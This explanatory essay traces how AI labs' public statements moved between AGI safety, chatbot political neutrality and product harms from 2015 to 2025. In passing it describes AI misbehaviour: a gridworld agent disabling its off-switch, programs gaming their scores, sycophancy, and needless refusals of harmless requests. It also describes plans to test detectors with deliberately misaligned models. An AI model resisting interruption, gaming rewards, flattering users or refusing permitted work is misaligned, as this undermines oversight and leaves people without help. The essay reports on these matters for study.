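# How AI Labs' Public Emphasis Moved Between AGI Safety, Political Neutrality and Product Concerns After ChatGPT

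## What did AI labs say about AGI safety before ChatGPT?

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that people in most of the world could use for free. Until then, the labs that said the most about the purpose of their work (OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic) described it largely as making future, very capable AI safe. As many people began using chatbots, they complained that the chatbots leaned to one political side, refused reasonable requests, got facts wrong or harmed people who relied on them, and the labs began to talk about these problems too. A lab's public emphasis is what it stresses in posts, policies, testimony and interviews, which can differ from what it does or how it spends its money.

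### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. A chess program does not qualify because it can only play chess. A system that could both keep a company's books and run its chemistry laboratory would come much closer. AGI safety is work and discussion aimed at preventing AGI from causing a catastrophe, such as research on how to build a machine that will let its operators switch it off. In 2018, Everitt, Lea and Hutter still called it an "emerging field" in *AGI Safety Literature Review*.

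Much of that research concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, described the problem to business readers as the difficulty of making sure an AI system does what humans want. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room, for example, has no reason to steer around a vase in its way. The most severe concern is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The standard example is a superhuman system that takes over resources people need to live.

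Product safety means preventing harm from AI systems now in use, such as dangerous advice, flattery of users or harm to minors. One example is a filter that stops an app from producing text that encourages self-harm. Political neutrality means that a model should not favour any political side in what it says, emphasises or refuses. A model that drafts a speech for stricter immigration rules but declines to draft one for looser rules is not neutral.

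Salience is how much public or professional attention an issue gets at a given time. Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and would soon co-found OpenAI, gave an example in a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He wrote that most big threats to humanity, such as an engineered virus, were "already widely feared", implying that superhuman machines were not.

### From Altman's blog to the Charter

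Altman thought people should already have been afraid of superhuman machine intelligence, which he called "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He considered a virus likelier but thought it would probably leave some people alive. He argued that a machine could be dangerous without being hostile. Programmers give a learning program a score to raise, and programs often raise their scores in ways that nobody predicted. Most goals, if a system pursues them far enough, could lead it to use resources that people depend on.

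In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman guessed that such machines were probably still decades away but asked governments to regulate their development anyway. He wanted the rules to cover deliberate misuse as well as accidents. Regulators would monitor the leading companies' progress, and beyond some checkpoint developers might have to work on computers with no network connection and have a person approve each round of the AI's self-improvement. Altman thanked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, for comments on the drafts.

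The AI safety field was small in 2015. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a survey for donors, put the annual budgets of two of the field's research institutes at about $1 million each. But Sam Altman raised the subject with a wider audience at a conference that June. Galef (2015) reported in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* that he said AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but produce great companies in the meantime, and that a president should commit perhaps $100 billion to safety research.

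OpenAI's introductory post that December was much milder (OpenAI, 2015). The founders wrote that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society "if built or used ...". They did not mention extinction. Their remedy was a non-profit laboratory that would publish its work and put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest.

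The launch post, as reproduced in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". OpenAI's page now lacks the word "safely", but so does the quotation in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a Slate Star Codex essay published six days after the launch. OpenAI therefore seems to have removed the word almost at once, so its absence is poor evidence that the company's views changed later. (Gioino (2026), *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, traces later edits to the formal mission statement, a separate text that also lost "safely".) The Slate Star Codex essay attacked OpenAI for being too open, comparing its plan to mailing every household instructions for a nuclear device that explodes if the builder makes a mistake. At this stage, at least some of OpenAI's critics wanted more concern about powerful AI.

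OpenAI turned its aims into commitments in its 2018 Charter. The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and gave OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI committed to "doing the research required to make AGI safe". It feared "late-stage AGI development becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

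In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. This promise was unusual for an ambitious lab, but also rather loose. OpenAI appointed no outside judge of whether a rival was safety-conscious enough, and left the details to case-by-case agreements. The Charter also gave OpenAI a reason to race, arguing that the company had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities to influence AGI's effects because advocacy alone would not be enough.

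### DeepMind, Anthropic and the plan of August 2022

DeepMind, a London lab that Google had bought in 2014, published technical work on the same worries. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of test worlds, none larger than ten squares by ten, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect points. One of them models the off-switch problem. The program has to cross a warehouse to a goal worth 50 points, and it loses one point for every step. The short route runs through a square where the program has an even chance of getting stuck and losing points until the run ends. A longer route passes over a button that disables the interruption. A program that maximises its points will take the longer route and press the button, because it loses far fewer points by taking a few extra steps than it would, on average, by risking an even chance of missing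 the goal.

The researchers wanted a program that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, so they kept a second score, hidden from the program, that counts only the runs that end without an interruption. On that score, the detour only wastes steps. They tried two learning algorithms of the time on the full set of worlds, and neither solved them satisfactorily.

Leike and colleagues chose their problems with AGI in mind, and described such long-term challenges as "complementary" to the short-term safety of systems already in use. So researchers at a leading lab already distinguished between the two kinds of work in 2017. In *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, Vika (2018) announced a regular outlet for this research. The blog's first post divided the field into specification (giving a system the right objective), robustness (keeping it safe when conditions change) and assurance (being able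 to monitor and control it).

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and Daniela Amodei, its vice-president of safety and policy, left to start Anthropic, and at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). In its May 2021 funding announcement, Anthropic (2021) described itself as "an AI safety and research company" but did not warn of catastrophe. It said it wanted large models to be reliable, steerable and interpretable, and expected to focus on research for the time being. Its next funding announcement, in 2022, contained no such warning either. Anthropic, by then about 40 people, reported raising a further $580 million and doing early work on making models "helpful and harmless".

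OpenAI was blunter in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), published in August, three months before ChatGPT. The company wrote that "unaligned AGI could pose substantial risks to humanity" and set out a three-stage plan. The plan started with a method already in commercial use, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. OpenAI had used about 20,000 hours of such feedback to produce InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3, and people preferred its answers to those of an untuned model a hundred times larger.

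The method assumes that people can tell good answers from bad ones. This becomes less true as the work gets harder, and a model might learn to produce whatever pleases its judges. OpenAI therefore planned to train models that help people to evaluate other models. In one experiment, a model wrote criticisms of its own summaries, and people who read the criticisms found 50% more flaws. In the last stage of the plan, AI systems would do most of the alignment research. OpenAI acknowledged in the post that this could fail because the least capable model that could help with the research might already be too dangerous to use.

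The company wrote that deciding "to whom these systems should be aligned" was an important challenge, but it did not address it in that post. People who later asked why a chatbot's answers reflected some people's values and not others' were asking roughly the same question.

### Misuse, bias and content rules

The labs also paid attention to nearer problems. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued any text it was given, but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses that worried the company, including misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. OpenAI published a much smaller model first and a somewhat larger one in May, and shared the biggest versions only with partners who worked on AI and security. It still linked the decision to AGI by quoting the Charter's forecast that safety concerns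 would reduce its publishing, and it presented the decision as an early experiment in withholding research.

In June 2020 OpenAI opened an API that let customers' software send text to GPT-3 and get text back (OpenAI, 2020). It described the product as a way to fund its work on AGI and to practise deploying powerful systems safely. It reviewed each application built on the API before launch and cut off uses such as harassment, radicalisation and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). It also acknowledged that the models showed biases, called the problem "extremely important", and prioritised fairness and representation when choosing among tens of thousands of applicants for research access.

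By November 2021, when OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list, its content rules covered nine categories, including hate, self-harm, malware and politics. Customers could not generate material to influence the political process or to campaign. The rule shows that OpenAI then saw the political danger as people using the model for propaganda, rather than the model having a slant of its own. In the company's posts of these years, "bias" mostly meant unfair treatment of social groups.

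The misuse OpenAI saw did not fully match what it had feared. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), its staff reported that they had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3, often for purposes that had not featured much in their planning. They had prepared for influence operations, but they also found advertisements for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. They also wrote that OpenAI had built InstructGPT to make progress on long-term alignment, then found that customers overwhelmingly preferred it, partly because it was less likely to produce harmful or incorrect text. Because the same research served both AGI safety and product safety, it is awkward to classify the lab's statements as being about one or the other.

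In June 2022, OpenAI joined two other developers, Cohere and AI21 Labs, in recommendations on misuse and bias, and OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) includes supporting statements from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. DeepMind, on a page titled *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful*, discussed bias and unfairness alongside technical safety and referred to "short and long-term risks". The page is undated, but it describes Google's researchers as colleagues at another lab, which suggests that it predates the 2023 merger of the two companies' AI teams.

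### Who was listening

The labs were mostly talking to people with a professional interest in AI. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) noted that OpenAI launched in the week of the field's biggest technical conference. Its founders were recruiting when they said they hoped their goal would matter most to "the best in the field". The alignment plan of 2022 ends with job advertisements, and Anthropic's first funding announcement ends with a call for researchers and engineers. Donors and investors mattered too. OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, a long-standing funder of work on existential risk, led Anthropic's first round. Clark (2018) addressed policymakers on OpenAI's behalf, telling Congress that AI safety was essentially the study of how to keep increasingly powerful systems predictable and interpretable.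 To most of these people, a lab's seriousness about AGI was probably a reason to join it, fund it or listen to it.

Ordinary users hardly figured in what labs said about safety before ChatGPT. Tens of thousands of developers had access to GPT-3 by late 2021, but most other people could use the model only through companies' products that OpenAI had reviewed. The reviewers were wariest of applications that let people type anything and get long answers back, and the rules excluded campaign material. Few people could therefore ask a model about abortion or a presidential candidate, dislike the answer and blame the lab. Anyone could do so after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate* describes OpenAI's models as free in most of the world. The labs' earlier silence about political neutrality may reflect a lack of complaints more than a considered ranking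 of risks.

The claim that the labs then moved from AGI safety to politics and product problems could mean two things. In the stronger sense, the newer concerns displaced AGI safety, and the labs said less about it than before. The weaker claim is that the labs kept talking about AGI safety but took up the newer concerns too, so its share of what they said may have fallen even if the amount did not.

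## What did the labs stress in the year after ChatGPT's release?

ChatGPT had more than 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch, according to the Brookings commentary *The politics of AI*. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned people not to rely on it for anything important, and said in a tweet quoted by VentureBeat that it was "incredibly limited" but good enough at some things to mislead people about its abilities. Complaints about its politics had begun by then.

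### The complaints about a "woke" chatbot

David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, gave ChatGPT several online political quizzes. On 5 December 2022, five days after the launch, he reported that its answers were broadly left-liberal, according to UnHerd. The next month Nate Hochman, a writer at the conservative magazine National Review, asked ChatGPT for stories that favoured opposite parties. When he asked for one about Donald Trump losing the 2020 election to voter fraud, he got a notice reading "False claim of voter fraud", Fox News reported. ChatGPT did write a story in which the Democrat Stacey Abrams lost the 2018 election for governor of Georgia because of voter suppression.

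Other conservatives began posting their own tests. Some objected that ChatGPT would not use a racial slur even to prevent an imaginary nuclear apocalypse, according to USA Today's *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023). On 1 February a tweet showed that ChatGPT would write a poem praising Joe Biden but not one praising Trump. The tweet had 29 million views within two days, Albergotti (2023) reported in *How ChatGPT inadvertently learned to avoid talking about Trump*. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had since cut ties with it, called the difference "a serious concern". Altman tweeted the same day that OpenAI was working to make the default settings "more neutral" and to let users adjust the system to their preferences "within broad bounds".

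Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told USA Today that most of this testing was playful, but he worried that chatbots might replace Google and Wikipedia as the place where people look things up. Albergotti thought ChatGPT's political answers mattered about as much as a Magic 8 Ball's, because it got so many basic facts wrong, but he found the worry about a more accurate successor understandable. So the people who complained about politics were also partly worried about future systems, though they feared these systems' influence on opinion rather than the loss of control that AGI safety researchers feared.

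### Early tests of political slant

In March, Rozado published a fuller study, *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023), as a brief for the conservative Manhattan Institute. He gave 15 political quizzes to the version of ChatGPT current on 9 January, entering its answers on each quiz's website and recording the result. Fourteen quizzes classified the answers as left-leaning and one as moderate. He got similar results when he repeated the quizzes. ChatGPT's answers favoured higher taxes on the wealthy, more immigration and legal abortion, and opposed the death penalty. Yet when Rozado asked about its politics, it mostly claimed to have none. He thought it legitimate for an AI system to say that vaccines do not cause autism, but wanted it to stay out of questions that evidence cannot settle.

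German researchers had reached a similar conclusion in January. They used 630 political statements from two voting-advice tools and a political quiz, and described ChatGPT's ideology as "pro-environmental, left-libertarian", The Decoder reported.

Rozado also tested the separate filter that OpenAI used to detect hateful text. He combined 356 unflattering adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 sentences, then ran them through the filter for each of dozens of social groups. The filter was more likely to flag the same insult when it was aimed at women rather than men, liberals rather than conservatives, or Democrats rather than Republicans. The party gap was small. The party label explained only about 2% of the variation in the filter's scores, while the choice between women and men explained about 8%. The scores did not consistently follow a left-wing ranking of victims, since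 the filter gave little protection to old people or poor people.

In mid-April, Brookings researchers tried a different design, telling ChatGPT to consider only facts and to answer each statement with "Support" or "Not support". They gave it every statement in a positive and a negative form, each in a fresh chat, and repeated each one three times. ChatGPT took a consistent position on five subjects, and each position was the usual one on the American left. It supported the statement that access to abortion should be a woman's right and rejected the reverse. The other four subjects were undocumented immigrants, single-payer healthcare, a ban on selling semi-automatic weapons and higher taxes on high incomes.

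On other subjects, ChatGPT rejected both statements in a pair, such as that a universal basic income would be good policy and that it would be bad policy. Brookings counted these pairs as inconsistencies and warned that a person who asked about only one of the statements would think ChatGPT had a settled view. But rejecting both may have been the better response to the instruction, since facts alone cannot decide whether a policy is good. If so, the consistent answers are more troubling, because in them ChatGPT presented contested value judgements as if the facts had settled them.

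These tests found a slant in the same direction, but they give little indication of its size in ordinary use. Few people ask a chatbot to fill in a political quiz, and a lean in one-word answers may not be as strong in a summary of a tax bill. The labs' own neutrality evaluations in 2025 and 2026 came closer to ordinary requests. The results also went out of date quickly. In mid-April, Brookings could still reproduce ChatGPT's refusal to write a poem about Trump, but in early May ChatGPT wrote one.

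### How training can tilt a model

OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*, published on 16 February 2023, explains how the company shaped ChatGPT's behaviour. The first step was pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text that includes parts of the internet. By completing sentences such as "instead of turning left, she turned", the model learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason. It also learns some of the biases of the people who wrote the text.

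OpenAI then fine-tuned the model on the ratings of human reviewers, as it had with InstructGPT. The model generalised from those ratings to unforeseen requests. OpenAI could not write a rule for every request, so it gave the reviewers guidelines for broad categories. Some were precise, such as an instruction not to complete requests for illegal content, while others left a lot to judgement, such as the advice to "avoid taking a position on controversial topics".

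A model can pick up a slant from training text that leans one way, reviewers who prefer answers that match their own views, or guidelines that favour one side. Brookings thought the reviewers might matter much more than the text, and quoted Altman saying on a podcast that he was most nervous about "the bias of the human feedback raters".

The model can also generalise badly from ratings that had nothing to do with politics. People at OpenAI told Albergotti that the company had never trained ChatGPT to avoid Trump and that they could not explain some of its refusals. Albergotti suggested that reviewers had probably marked down inflammatory answers. Because much of the online writing about Trump is abusive, the model may have learned to associate his name with such answers and to refuse even a request for a harmless poem. Alexander Zubatov, a conservative commentator, was not persuaded, because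 some of ChatGPT's disclaimers looked to him as if engineers had written them in by hand.

Rozado showed that a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's politics. He created RightWingGPT by training an OpenAI model closely related to ChatGPT on 354 right-leaning answers to quiz questions and 224 longer answers, some inspired by conservative writers such as Thomas Sowell. He enlarged this set by having another model reword the questions. The computing cost less than $300. On quizzes left out of the training, RightWingGPT consistently gave right-of-centre answers. The experiment does not show that fine-tuning gave ChatGPT its slant, which would require comparing the model before and after OpenAI's reviewers had worked on it.

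There may be no way to remove the slant entirely. *Ethico-Political Universe of ChatGPT* (2023) argues that almost no ethical rule worth having is accepted by everyone, and that by trying to make ChatGPT ethical, OpenAI also placed it on the political left. If that is right, a lab that trains its chatbot to avoid harm has already taken some political positions, whether or not it meant to.

### Two posts in eight days

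That week OpenAI also had to answer for Microsoft's just-released Bing chatbot, which was built on OpenAI's technology and had unnerved some of the people who tried it. Fortune (2023) reported that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said this was the sort of conversation "we need to be having", and in the open. Bass (2023), in *Buzzy ChatGPT chatbot is so error-prone*, described OpenAI's 16 February post as a response to reports of bias, inaccuracy and inappropriate behaviour, when the online right was already talking about "WokeGPT".

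OpenAI conceded that many of the complaints were valid. It published the part of its reviewer guidelines on political and controversial subjects, which barred reviewers from favouring any political group. It called any biases that still emerged "bugs, not features". In *‘I can’t answer that’*, Kopytoff (2023) compared OpenAI's ideal chatbot to a good politician who dances around difficult questions.

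OpenAI promised to improve ChatGPT's default behaviour so that it refused fewer reasonable requests, accepted fewer bad ones and made fewer things up. It also promised to let users customise the system, even to produce outputs that OpenAI's own staff strongly disagreed with, and to seek public input on the defaults and on the limits that no user could change.

Customisation would let each user choose a voice, so OpenAI would not need to find a single neutral one, which was the hardest part of the problem. But OpenAI warned that taking customisation to the extreme would produce "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". Rozado feared the same thing, and thought that people would gravitate to the chatbots that agreed with them and so grow further apart.

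Although this post dealt with politics, OpenAI presented it as part of AGI safety. It filed the post under "Safety" and opened with its AGI mission, which it gave as the reason it thought about the behaviour of the systems it built "in the run-up to AGI". It also applied principles it had written for AGI to what a chatbot should say about Trump, defending user choice and public input by citing its Charter, which commits it to avoid "undue concentration of power". OpenAI explained in a footnote that it had deliberately confined the post to the near term.

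Altman was talking about larger dangers that same week. On 19 February, Mollman (2023) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman frets over ‘potentially scary’ A.I. tools* that he was also concerned about how "people of the future will view us". On 24 February, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which noted that some people in the field considered the risks of AGI fictitious, and said OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential". It said a misaligned superintelligent system could do "grievous harm to the world", as could an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in the technology.

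OpenAI planned to address these risks by releasing steadily more powerful systems and learning from each one. It argued that a gradual transition to AGI would give people time to adapt and to work out what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low". It said that labs might later need outside review before training new systems, and that the most advanced labs might need to agree to limit how fast their use of computing power grew. OpenAI also wanted governments to have insight into the largest training runs.

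In both posts, OpenAI wrote that society should set wide bounds and let individual users adjust the system within them. It also planned in both to ask outsiders for input and submit to audits. The AGI post mentions political slant only briefly, listing "how to combat bias" beside job displacement among the questions society will face. The topic still fits the post's argument, because if society learns to govern AGI through gradual release, a public dispute over a chatbot's poems is low-stakes practice. This position was convenient for a company with a product to sell, since it made every embarrassment a reason to keep releasing products.

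### The objections of Alexander and Soares

Some of the people who worried most about AGI thought OpenAI's plan was inadequate. Scott Alexander, who had criticised OpenAI's openness on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2015, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He compared the plan to a hypothetical promise by ExxonMobil to pump oil as usual until climate change became a real threat, and then do whatever environmentalists asked.

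Alexander mainly argued that researchers need years to learn how to control a superhuman system, and that every advance in AI, even a harmless chatbot, brings that system closer. He pointed to the forecasting site Metaculus, where the expected date of superintelligence had moved from about 2043 to 2031. This would leave alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty, though he suspected the forecasters had overreacted. He also thought OpenAI was not following its own advice to let society adapt gradually. In his view, that would require waiting after each release until people and researchers had caught up. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft with Bing in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

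Alexander then made better arguments for OpenAI's approach than OpenAI had published. A careful lab might race ahead early, then use its lead to do safety research once there were dangerous systems to study. Fast progress might also use up the easy discoveries, so that later progress would depend on giant computers, which take time to build and are hard to hide. Or an early scare might rally governments while there was still time. Alexander doubted all of these arguments. Rivals had matched OpenAI's language models within months, so its lead kept disappearing, and each argument relied on companies and governments behaving much better in the future than they were at the time.

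Nate Soares, executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superhuman AI, had commented on a draft that Altman shared with him. He welcomed the sentence about existential risk but doubted that OpenAI would act on it. He argued that experience with weak systems would not help much if humanity had only one chance to get a far stronger one right. He also expected sharp jumps in ability that gradual releases would not smooth out. He thought capabilities research was so far ahead that alignment research would need years to catch up even if capabilities work stopped immediately. He considered OpenAI's wish for broad access to AGI, at least in the early years, close to wanting a nuclear bomb in every household. Altman adjusted some of the wording but, by Soares's account, did not engage much with the main disagreements.

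OpenAI had partly answered Alexander and Soares in its text. It called the separation of safety from capabilities a "false dichotomy", because its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, and it repeated its 2022 plan to have AI help people evaluate AI. It accepted that safety progress had to increase relative to capability progress. It also wrote that it would change its plans significantly if the dangers of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits. But Alexander and Soares had the stronger argument on two points, because OpenAI named no test that would show when this had happened and did not explain how anyone could recover from a first serious failure.

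Both complained that OpenAI's conduct did not match its words. Neither accused it of talking too little about AGI safety, and Alexander even thought the post might be the start of a real improvement.

### Anthropic, the pause letter and Musk

Two weeks later, on 8 March, Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which warned that results "could be catastrophic" if very powerful systems pursued dangerous goals or made innocent mistakes where the stakes were high. Its funding announcements of 2021 and 2022 had contained no such warning. The company put the chance of broadly human-level AI within ten years at more than 10%, and admitted that nobody yet knew how to train such a system to reliably behave well.

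Anthropic did not know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, so it planned for three cases. If the problem is easy, existing techniques are nearly enough, and the main risks are misuse and the social effects of automation. In the middle case, a catastrophe is plausible, but a large research effort can prevent it. If the problem is close to impossible, Anthropic's job would be to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world could stop development. Anthropic warned that the worst case might look like the best one until very powerful systems existed.

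Anthropic also listed toxicity, bias, dishonesty, sycophancy and a "stated desire for power" as ways AI had already departed from its makers' intentions, and thought some of them might be early versions of the problems to come. It did not discuss whether a chatbot should be politically neutral. It published its views because "more people have become aware of AI progress", so public attention gave Anthropic a reason to talk more about catastrophe.

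The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In support, it quoted OpenAI's AGI post, which had said that at some point it might be important to get independent review and limit the growth of computing power, and added, "That point is now." By early May the letter had more than 27,000 signatures, including those of Musk, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and at least three DeepMind researchers.

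The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the letter calling for a pause. Altman said that it lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". Its signatories raised both near-term and long-term concerns, asking whether to let machines flood the world with propaganda and take over fulfilling jobs, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation.

Musk combined the complaint about political bias with the one about catastrophic risk. He had called ChatGPT's "woke bias" "extremely concerning", as Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'* reported. In April, weeks after signing the letter, he told the television host Tucker Carlson that he would build a "truth-seeking" rival. He argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of it. The argument is weak, since a system can find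 something interesting without protecting it, but it let a founder present a less "woke" chatbot as a safety measure. Musk launched his company, xAI, in July.

### Altman's two messages in May

Altman gave a rather different account of AI risk that May. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) dealt mostly with product safety, describing OpenAI's work on privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation and cybersecurity. He wrote that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before its release, and that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for forbidden content and 40% more likely to produce factual content.

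Altman turned to more powerful systems towards the end. He mentioned that an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, had tested whether GPT-4 could carry out certain actions on its own, and he suggested that the government consider licensing or registering models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities". He did not mention extinction or discuss political slant, and he cited the February post about slant only in a note to a sentence on "the bounds of AI system behavior".

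Six days after the hearing, Altman was much more direct in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which he wrote with two other OpenAI leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. It discussed systems far more capable than AGI, and they thought such systems were conceivable within ten years. "Given the possibility of existential risk," they wrote, "we can't just be reactive." They proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would inspect the most powerful projects and could restrict their deployment.

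In the same post, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the new authority should concentrate on existential risk and leave individual countries to decide such things as "what an AI should be allowed to say". They thought the risks of current systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies, and they did not want to "water down" the focus on superintelligence by applying the same standards to weaker models. Three months after promising to fix ChatGPT's politics, they were explicitly ranking that sort of problem below existential risk. The ranking also suited the company, since less capable models would not have needed licences or audits.

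On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported that more than 350 people signed, among them Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, also signed. IT Brew (2023) noted that Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them and led AI research at Meta, did not.

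According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, one of its purposes was to publicize how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Because the statement was short, people could sign it without agreeing on how likely extinction was or what to do about it. Signing did not commit a lab to anything, and some critics charged that such talk drew attention away from present harms. But the statement is very strong evidence of what the labs emphasized in public. Six months after ChatGPT's release, the heads of three leading labs had signed a statement containing the word "extinction", which OpenAI's founders had avoided in 2015.

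### Superalignment and Preparedness

In July, OpenAI announced a new team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), warning that superintelligence could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction" and might arrive within the decade. As in the last stage of its 2022 plan, OpenAI wanted AI to do much of the alignment work, starting with an automated researcher of roughly human ability. The team would check the method by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether its tests detected them.

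OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. OpenAI dissolved the team the following year, and people familiar with it told Fortune (2024) that it never received that share. The announcement was still a stronger statement of emphasis than the 2022 plan, which used milder language and set no deadline.

When OpenAI announced its superintelligence project, it wrote that the team's work was "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models like ChatGPT, and on other risks such as misuse, disinformation, bias, discrimination, addiction and overreliance. The company felt the need to reassure readers that the project would not crowd out product safety. A shift away from AGI safety would have produced the opposite worry, that product concerns were crowding out AGI safety.

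By December OpenAI was drafting a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities a lab will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Mądry (2023) described it to a Senate forum in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*. His team would begin with four dangers: persuasion tailored to individuals, cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models that act on their own. OpenAI would measure each danger, forecast its growth and set thresholds that would trigger changes to its security and releases. Mądry wanted to replace "hypothetical scenarios" with measurements. This shifted OpenAI's discussion of catastrophe from the distant possibility of a rogue superintelligence towards abilities it could test for in its next model.

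Mądry also called this work "just one piece" of OpenAI's approach to safety, and said other people at the company were handling problems such as bias, hallucination and misuse. His first category, persuasion, is hard to assign to either kind of concern. A model that can change people's minds one at a time is both a product already in use and a political danger, and OpenAI was now also studying it as a possible source of catastrophe.

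### Addition in 2023

The record of 2023 strongly suggests that the labs added political and product concerns to their emphasis on AGI safety rather than replacing it. OpenAI published its plan for AGI eight days after its post on political bias, and its warnings grew stronger over the following months. Anthropic began to warn publicly of catastrophe.

What a lab stressed seems to have depended on its audience at least as much as on the date. OpenAI promised neutrality to users who were angry about a poem, and talked to senators about child safety and accuracy. It kept its starkest language for its own posts about superintelligence, which it also used to recruit researchers. Within a month, Altman submitted a statement to the Senate that didn't include the word "extinction" and then signed another that was almost entirely about extinction.

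Political neutrality received the least attention of the three themes. OpenAI gave it one substantial post and a set of guidelines, and Anthropic, which had only begun to deploy its chatbot Claude, did not discuss it in its statement of views. This account draws on a dozen prominent documents, most of them from OpenAI, so it cannot show each theme's share of the labs' total output. AGI safety dominated the announcements that made the news, but it may have become less prominent across the many product announcements that got little attention.

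## How did everyday product problems become part of AI safety?

When OpenAI announced its superintelligence team in July 2023, it said the team would not replace its existing work on bias, addiction and overreliance. Over the next two years, hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots and ran into problems that the labs' safety tests often did not cover. By May 2025, OpenAI was promising to hold back a chatbot that flattered its users too much, as it would one that posed other safety risks.

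### Refusals and invented facts

Users in 2023 complained that ChatGPT refused harmless requests, such as the poem about Trump, and that it stated falsehoods with confidence. These problems were hard to fix together because a model that attempts more questions will probably get more of them wrong, while a more cautious one will refuse more. OpenAI promised in February to do better on both, and Altman told the Senate in May that the company's work on accuracy was part of making its products safe.

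Needless refusals are awkward to classify as a safety problem, because safety training often causes them. OpenAI addressed them in May 2024 in the first draft of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) gives an example in which the model should refuse in one line when someone asks how to get away with shoplifting, but should list shoplifting methods when a shop owner asks which ones to look out for. OpenAI marked refusing the shop owner as the wrong answer. A thief could use the same list, but OpenAI regarded that as misuse by a person rather than misbehaviour by the model.

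The full draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) told models to keep refusals to a sentence, "never be preachy", and never refuse to translate, summarise or analyse text the user had supplied. So within 18 months of ChatGPT's release, OpenAI had written down that too much caution was a fault.

Invented facts, which the field calls hallucinations, were slower to be treated as a safety problem. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as late as spring 2025 the company used its tests for deception and hallucination mostly to track progress, and a bad result did not usually stop a release. Whatever OpenAI said publicly about accuracy, it did not yet treat false statements the way it treated risks such as help with a bioweapon.

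### Gemini's pictures

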